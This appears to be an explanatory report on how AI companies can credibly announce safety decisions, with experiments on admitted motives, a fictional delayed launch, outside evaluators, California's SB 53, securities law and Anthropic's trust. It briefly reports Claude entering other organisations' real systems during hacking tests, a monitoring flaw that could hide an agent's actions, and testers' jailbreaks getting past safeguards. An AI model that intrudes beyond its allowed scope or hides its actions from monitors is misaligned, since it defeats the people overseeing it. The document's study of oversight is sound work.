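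The results may conflict for several reasons. Carbon storage was controversial in the Netherlands in 2010, when the original team collected its data, and much less so in Norway in 2023. Almost half of the Norwegian participants couldn't correctly identify the motive they had just read, although leaving them out barely changed the result. The original finding may also have been a fluke, since the samples were small. Terwel's experiments provide little independent support for it, because they used the same technology in the same country and he worked on both projects.

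In *Communicated and attributed motives for sustainability initiatives in the energy industry*, however, van Prooijen, Bartels and Meester found that admitting a financial motive can make a company seem less sincere. They told 117 people in the Netherlands that a fictional oil company was cutting its own emissions out of concern for the environment. When the company also admitted a financial motive, its average sincerity rating fell from 3.89 to 3.53 and its average selfishness rating rose from 4.08 to 4.63. Admitting that the law required the cuts also made the company seem less sincere, but not more selfish.

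Van Prooijen and colleagues suspect that people look for hidden motives more when a company does something unfamiliar, like storing carbon underground, than when it cleans up its own operations. If so, the admission made many readers suspicious who hadn't been before, as it did the unsuspecting students in 2003. An admission probably helps a company whose readers are already suspicious, and may do it a little harm otherwise.

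### When a good deed backfires

In *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Activities on Companies*, Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz (2006) examined what makes people suspicious. They told 128 students about a fictional tobacco company that gave money to cancer charities or to environmental ones. Students learned about the gifts from either the company's advertising or an independent organisation. A control group, which read nothing about gifts, rated the company 3.27 out of 7.

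Gifts to environmental charities raised the rating to 4.38 when the independent organisation reported them. Gifts to cancer charities lowered it to 2.31 when the company announced them, a worse result than giving nothing. The other two combinations of charity and source made no clear difference. A second experiment, with 124 students and the oil company Exxon, produced the same pattern.

In every version, the students were almost certain that the company wanted to improve its image. They disagreed about whether it also cared about the cause, and their opinion of the company depended largely on whether they believed it did. A visible selfish motive therefore doesn't ruin a company's case if people believe the other motive is real too.

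In a third experiment, with 139 students, the tobacco company advertised its support for cancer charities. Its rating rose to 4.17 when it gave $18.3 million and spent $2.1 million on the advertising, but fell to 1.63 when it gave $2.1 million and spent $18.3 million. The students apparently treated the larger gift as a costly signal.

An AI company that warns about its own model is in much the same position as a tobacco company that gives to cancer research. Its good deed concerns a harm that its business could cause, and the public usually hears about the deed from the company.

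### How far the findings apply to AI companies

None of these experiments involved an AI company. Most of the participants were students or their friends, who read a short text about an invented company and answered questions straight away. Regulators, investors and journalists read more carefully, and they can wait to see what the company does. Giving money to charity is also different from holding back a product.

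The case for admitting a gain is stronger for a large AI company. An admission is risky because it may alert readers who had not noticed the gain, but the company's critics will usually point it out within hours. Anthropic, for example, left the running costs of Mythos out of its announcement although they had already leaked.

The experiments also measured whether people trusted a company, but not whether the company deserved that trust. An admission that made people trust a dishonest company would count as a success in these studies. Companies can learn from them how to be believed, but the public also needs enough information to recognise when a company shouldn't be believed.

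### The order of an announcement

An announcement can give readers that information in six steps:

1. **The decision.** The company says what it will do, from when, and who is exempt.
2. **The main reason.** This is the reason that would have been enough alone. If two reasons would each have been enough, or neither would, the company says so.
3. **What the organisation gains.** This includes gains to the people who decided. It comes early because readers are already wondering what else could explain the decision, and because news reports often leave out the later paragraphs.
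4. **What the decision costs.** The company gives the net cost, so that it doesn't present a convenient decision as a sacrifice.
5. **What would reverse it.** The company copies the conditions from its decision record.
6. **Where readers can check the evidence.** The company names the documents and who holds them.

The experiments compared motives, not the order of paragraphs, so the order is a matter of judgement. A company acting under a legal duty should give that duty as its main reason, even though doing so may make it seem less sincere.

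### One delayed launch, announced twice

Ferrant, the fictional company that is short of chips, had planned to launch its hacking-capable model Osprey on 16 March. After deciding on 2 March to hold it back, it could publish this:

> At Ferrant, safety comes first. Osprey is our most powerful model yet, with abilities the world has never seen. After careful thought, we have made the difficult decision to delay its launch while we strengthen our safeguards. We look forward to sharing Osprey with everyone when the time is right.

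Nothing in it has to be false. A better version would be:

> We are delaying the public launch of Osprey, which we had planned for 16 March. Twelve partners will still use it to repair software. The main reason for the delay is that criminals could use Osprey to break into computer networks. Outside testers tried 300 times to get its help with an attack, and 39 of those attempts got past our safeguards. We also gain from the delay. We have only a third of the spare chips a full launch would need, and the four executives who made the decision own shares, which may rise in value if people hear that we have a powerful model. The chip shortage alone would not have stopped us from opening a waiting list. By not opening one, we are giving up about $3 million a month in sales. The testers will make 300 new attempts. If none succeeds, we will launch within 30 days, through a waiting list if chips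 are still short. We will review the decision on 1 June in any case. The testers' report is on their website. A law firm has held our decision record since 2 March and will publish it on 1 June, with monthly figures on our spare chips.

The better version leaves out "Safety comes first" because Ferrant would write it whatever its reasons were, and leaves out the boasts about power because they are advertising. It replaces the boasts with test results as evidence of danger. These results are also embarrassing for Ferrant, since 39 attempts defeated its own safeguards. The better version mentions the partners because a reader of the first version would have thought that nobody was using Osprey.

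The most important change is that Ferrant admits it is short of chips. Customers who have waited for its other products probably know about the shortage and would suspect that it was the real reason. Ferrant gives the shortage as a fraction, which tells competitors less than the number of chips would. It then answers the same-decision test by saying that, with the shortage alone, it would have opened a waiting list. Readers can check this later because Ferrant promises to launch through a waiting list.

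The revised announcement replaces "difficult decision" with the $3 million Ferrant is giving up. A full launch would bring in $9 million a month at the same rate, but Ferrant doesn't have the chips for one, so it can't count the larger figure as a sacrifice. The revision also replaces "when the time is right" with a test and a deadline, because the original phrase would have let Ferrant wait for more chips and call the delay caution. The final paragraph is new, and it leaves the rejected alternatives and the dissent to the record.

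If a lack of chips alone would have led Ferrant to delay Osprey, this version would be misleading, and the second paragraph would have to begin with the chips.

### Candour as a tactic

Some people will object that a company can admit its gains just to win trust, and some of the advice based on these experiments recommends almost that. Coppock reports that Grier suggests a company find out how sceptical its customers are, and says it can sometimes "subtly admit" its own benefit. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Perception of Deception* adds that a company with unsuspecting customers does slightly better by mentioning only the social benefits.

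A company that followed this advice would admit a gain only after people had noticed it, so they would learn nothing new from the admission. It might even distract them from another gain. For example, Ferrant could admit to the chip shortage, which its customers know about, and not mention the executives' shares.

The tactic should also become less effective as it spreads. In the example with invented numbers, a frank company was four times as likely to make an admission as an evasive one. If evasive companies learn that admissions win trust and start making them 80% of the time, as frank companies do, an admission will no longer help anyone tell the two kinds of company apart.

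Any company can write "we also benefit", so the admission is weak evidence of its motives. Only claims that outsiders can check avoid this problem. For example, if a company promises to launch within 30 days of a successful test, outsiders can see whether it does. If it keeps the promise, customers get what they were told to expect, even if the company made the promise for tactical reasons.

A company can choose which checkable facts to mention in an announcement. It can limit that choice by copying in everything its decision record lists under "who gains". Once the company publishes the record, readers can compare the two and ask about anything missing. Ferrant's readers, for example, would find the share sale planned for the autumn, which its announcement doesn't mention. Ferrant would then have to explain the omission, and securities law might be a good enough reason.

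## Outside checks and penalties for false statements

An outsider with access to Ferrant's files could check nearly everything in the better version of its announcement, including the date of the decision record, the testers' results, the lost sales and whether the company kept its 30-day rule. But the outsider couldn't confirm from the files that hacking was the main reason for the delay. The files could disprove it, for instance if they showed that the decision came before the tests. Otherwise an auditor would have to infer the motive, as a court does, from what the executives wrote and from questioning the ones who disagreed.

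### Reviews of companies' risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risks from its models are low, and METR has reviewed parts of several. In its first published review, METR (2025) obtained more non-public evidence and concluded that Anthropic had, on balance, good reasons for what it removed from the public version. For a later review, METR (2026) read the unredacted report and assessed the redactions against four criteria. Readers of the public versions therefore know that someone outside the company has seen the missing passages.

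A review from May 2026 was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, and agreed with it only because of later evidence, including its own tests.

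Reviewers can also be limited by what they get to see. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but removed nothing, and they kept all their conclusions. Reviewers who have only the company's own account can find a bad argument in it, but they have little chance of noticing an incident it leaves out.

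Preparing for an outside review can reveal incidents that a company has missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Without METR's request, the company might have kept reporting three incidents in good faith.

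### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Dario Amodei proposed *embedded* evaluators, who would work inside a company with access like an employee's. They would report incidents and check that the company follows its safety rules. Holland & Knight notes that he compared them to the supervisors that American regulators station inside large banks.

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several flaws, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive material from the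 summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any removals.

The terms were better for a separate investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They could state publicly that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they marked.

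Anthropic now gives METR, an outside evaluator, much more access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

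METR still cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The exclusion of privileged information makes motives harder to investigate, because when executives discuss a decision with their lawyers, the best record of their reasons may be in documents METR can't read.

Six people also can't continuously supervise a whole company. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice, and said he would treat Anthropic's arrangement as a pilot. But six people could investigate a single decision, such as the withholding of Mythos, very thoroughly.

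Sam Altman promised the same kind of access in September, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall far short of Altman's promise. They are short pilots, and the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and will not check whether the company follows its own safety practices. OpenAI says it is meeting commitments it made in a White House accord, which thezvi finds plausible, but Altman's promise went further than those commitments.

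Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo is allowed to report that. This condition would be a serious obstacle in an investigation of motives, because much of the evidence is what people remember from meetings, and a company could use the rule to keep most of that evidence out of a report. The rule does less harm in Apollo's actual assignment, which is to find out whether models secretly work against their developers.

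### Audit standards and company grades

Miles Brundage, who disputed OpenAI's account of the GPT-2 decision, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI was set up to develop and advocate standards for audits, not to audit companies itself. It has proposed four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's conduct, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. A scale like this would help readers judge how thorough an audit was, because companies can use "independent audit" for both a week spent reviewing one document and a year of work on site.

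The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies on the basis of public documents and their survey answers. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

The index makes it easy to compare what companies have published, and the companies don't choose the graders. But the graders can't inspect a company's files. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidate. A reader could ask the testers to confirm this, but the grade doesn't show why OpenAI invited them.

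### Who chooses the auditor

Conrad Stosz, who used to run CAISI, the American government's testing centre, objects that companies want to set the auditing criteria as well as choose the evaluators. He also told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that it was unclear what "embedded" meant and whether evaluators could investigate thoroughly without losing their independence. Stosz now works for Transluce, which OpenAI later chose as one of its four evaluators. His new job doesn't weaken his argument, because giving the work to CAISI could take business from Transluce.

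The companies answer that they can't wait for the government. OpenAI's representatives say that laboratories need independent auditors if the government won't regulate them, and the company's spokesperson said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". thezvi quotes Amodei as writing in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

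This explains why the checks are voluntary, but not why each company has to pick its own evaluator. Several companies could instead pay into a common fund and let an outside board assign evaluators. A government agency would not automatically be neutral either. President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax", and his administration has been fighting Anthropic in court.

The companies also influence the criteria for outside evaluations. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends how to design them, and OpenAI's November agreement gave METR a narrower assignment than METR had proposed. OpenAI set a better example when it released its gpt-oss models. It says it recorded which of the assessors' recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others, so readers could see where it and the assessors disagreed.

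Payment is the most obvious conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, so Accenture could lose far more than an audit fee if it published a damaging report. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a laboratory while doing other significant business with it.

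METR takes no payment from AI companies, and its *Updates* records about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, but it still needs the companies to give it access. METR admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies had affected its work. It had let companies withdraw from the exercise silently and set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. If companies with something to hide are the most likely to withdraw, the published results will look too good.

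Even a frank reviewer can't help readers much if the company removes the evidence. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's study of the company's pace of development, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat. A neutral third party, such as a retired judge, could read disputed passages and decide whether each one contains a trade secret.

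### What a false safety statement could cost

California's SB 53 comes closest to a law against false statements about AI safety. Since January 2026, it has prohibited developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from these models or how they manage those risks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and tell the truth about whether they do. A statement does not break the law if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

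That alone is too little to deter a large company. If a false statement had raised the proceeds of Anthropic's $81 billion share sale by 0.1%, the company would have gained $81 million.

SB 53 is also poorly suited to penalizing false reasons. Suppose a company withholds a dangerous model because it lacks chips, but says the danger was its reason. Its statement about the risk is true, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the false reason misled people about how the company manages risk.

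Another weakness of SB 53 is that a company may write a separate, weaker safety framework to comply with it. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The campaigner Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, calls it weaker than the policy and says it puts no binding limits on Anthropic's internal use of models. If so, Anthropic could break a promise in the better-known policy without breaking the framework that the law enforces. Congress could also override SB 53. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have displaced significant parts of state law, although Amodei later argued that states should stay free to go further in most areas.

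A company can owe far more under securities law. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains a materially false statement or is misleading because it leaves out a fact. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Their damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offering price.

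Anthropic sold about 976 million shares at $83. Suppose a false safety claim in the prospectus came to light and the shares fell to $70. Under Section 11, the buyers could recover up to $13 a share, or about $12.7 billion in total, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause. If the shares fell only from $97 to $85, they would recover nothing, because the price would still be above $83.

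For statements outside the offering documents, such as an interview or a blog post, investors generally have to prove that the company made a false statement knowingly or recklessly. Vague claims are hard to challenge wherever they appear. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the draft prospectus as describing a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", a claim that an investor would struggle to prove false.

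In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a bank's directors urged minority shareholders to accept a merger, saying that the price was high. A shareholder argued that the directors didn't believe this and backed the merger to keep their seats. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a statement of reasons can be a false statement of fact, both about why the directors acted and about the subject of their reasons, in this case the value of the shares. But a hidden motive alone was not enough for a claim; the directors also had to have misled shareholders about the shares' value. The case concerned a request for shareholders' votes, but under the same reasoning an AI company that used safety as a pretext would probably escape liability if everything it said about the danger was true.

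In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these laws, settled several cases over exaggerated claims about AI:

- The investment adviser Delphia paid $225,000. It had said that it used clients' data in its AI to choose investments, but it had not done so.
- Global Predictions paid $175,000 over claims that included calling itself the first regulated AI financial adviser.
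- Rimar Capital and two of its executives paid $310,000 in penalties. The firm had raised nearly $4 million with false claims about trading with AI.

All three cases were about what the companies' AI could do or how they used it, which investigators could check against the software. None required the SEC to prove why a company had made a decision.

### Employees who report a false reason

Staff often know more about a decision than any auditor. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

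These protections leave out many of the people who would know if a company had a different reason from the one it gave. A finance employee who saw that price had determined the date of a share listing would not normally count as safety staff. The law also doesn't list private evaluators among the people staff may report to. According to thezvi, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Whatever the real reason for the firings, other employees may now tell evaluators less.

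Federal law covers more employees but fewer subjects. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, so it began to cover Anthropic's staff when the company listed. It won't cover OpenAI's staff until OpenAI lists. The Dodd-Frank Act also protects people who report securities violations to the SEC, even at private companies. It offers them 10% to 30% of the money collected when the penalties exceed $1 million, so someone who reported a case the size of Delphia's would receive nothing.

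Some employees leave before speaking out. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and then publicly criticised the industry's safety culture, as thezvi describes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Former employees cannot be fired for what they say, but they can no longer see what the company does next.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic also has an internal check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei. To stop a product launch, it would normally have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors would then have to overrule management. That might work for a decision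 that takes months, but probably not for a launch only days away.

The Trust may be able to act more quickly on the most dangerous models. The review of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* counts the Trust among the bodies that can veto large advances in capability. But Anthropic can change that policy at any time.

The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and also lets them elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it. The share protects the founders from other investors, but the company is still exposed to the founders' own interest in its share price. Each founder held between 241 and 246 million ordinary shares, counting some options, worth more than $23 billion at the first day's closing price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to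 charity, which reduces that interest but doesn't remove it.

The Trust's control of the board suggests that it could overrule a commercial decision against the founders' wishes, but this is disputed. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

The board's other arrangements don't settle whether the Trust has real power. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, made up of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Stock exchange rules also let Anthropic go without an independent nominating committee because the Trust controls the board, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The best evidence of the Trust's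 power would be a dated record showing that the Trust or its directors had changed a profitable decision.

### The cheapest adequate check for each claim

A full audit would be a waste of money for many claims. The table gives the cheapest check that should be adequate for each kind of claim, and what it would leave uncertain.

| Claim | Cheapest adequate check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
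| "We wrote this record before the announcement" | A time-stamped hash, with the file opened later | Whether the record is complete and honest |
| "We spent this much on safety" | An accountant compares the ledger with a published definition | Whether the work achieved anything |
| "This share of our compute went to safety" | An auditor samples logged jobs and compares the total with invoices | Compute that somebody else paid for |
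| "The model failed a safety test" | An outside tester repeats the test on the same version | Whether the test reflects real danger |
| "We had only this many incidents" | An evaluator searches a random sample of transcripts | Rare incidents outside the sample |
| "We followed our safety policy" | An embedded evaluator reads the approvals and can publish without a veto | Breaches that nobody recorded |
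| "We will release it when the safeguards pass" | A named tester, a public pass mark and a deadline | Whether the company worked slowly on purpose |
| "Our trustees can stop us" | A lawyer reads the governing documents, then looks for a case where they did | Whether they would act under pressure |
| "Safety was our main reason" | An outsider reads the sealed decision record and interviews those who disagreed | The motive itself |
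| "We would have done it without the financial benefit" | Observers wait until safety and profit favour different choices | Whether the company's motives have changed since |
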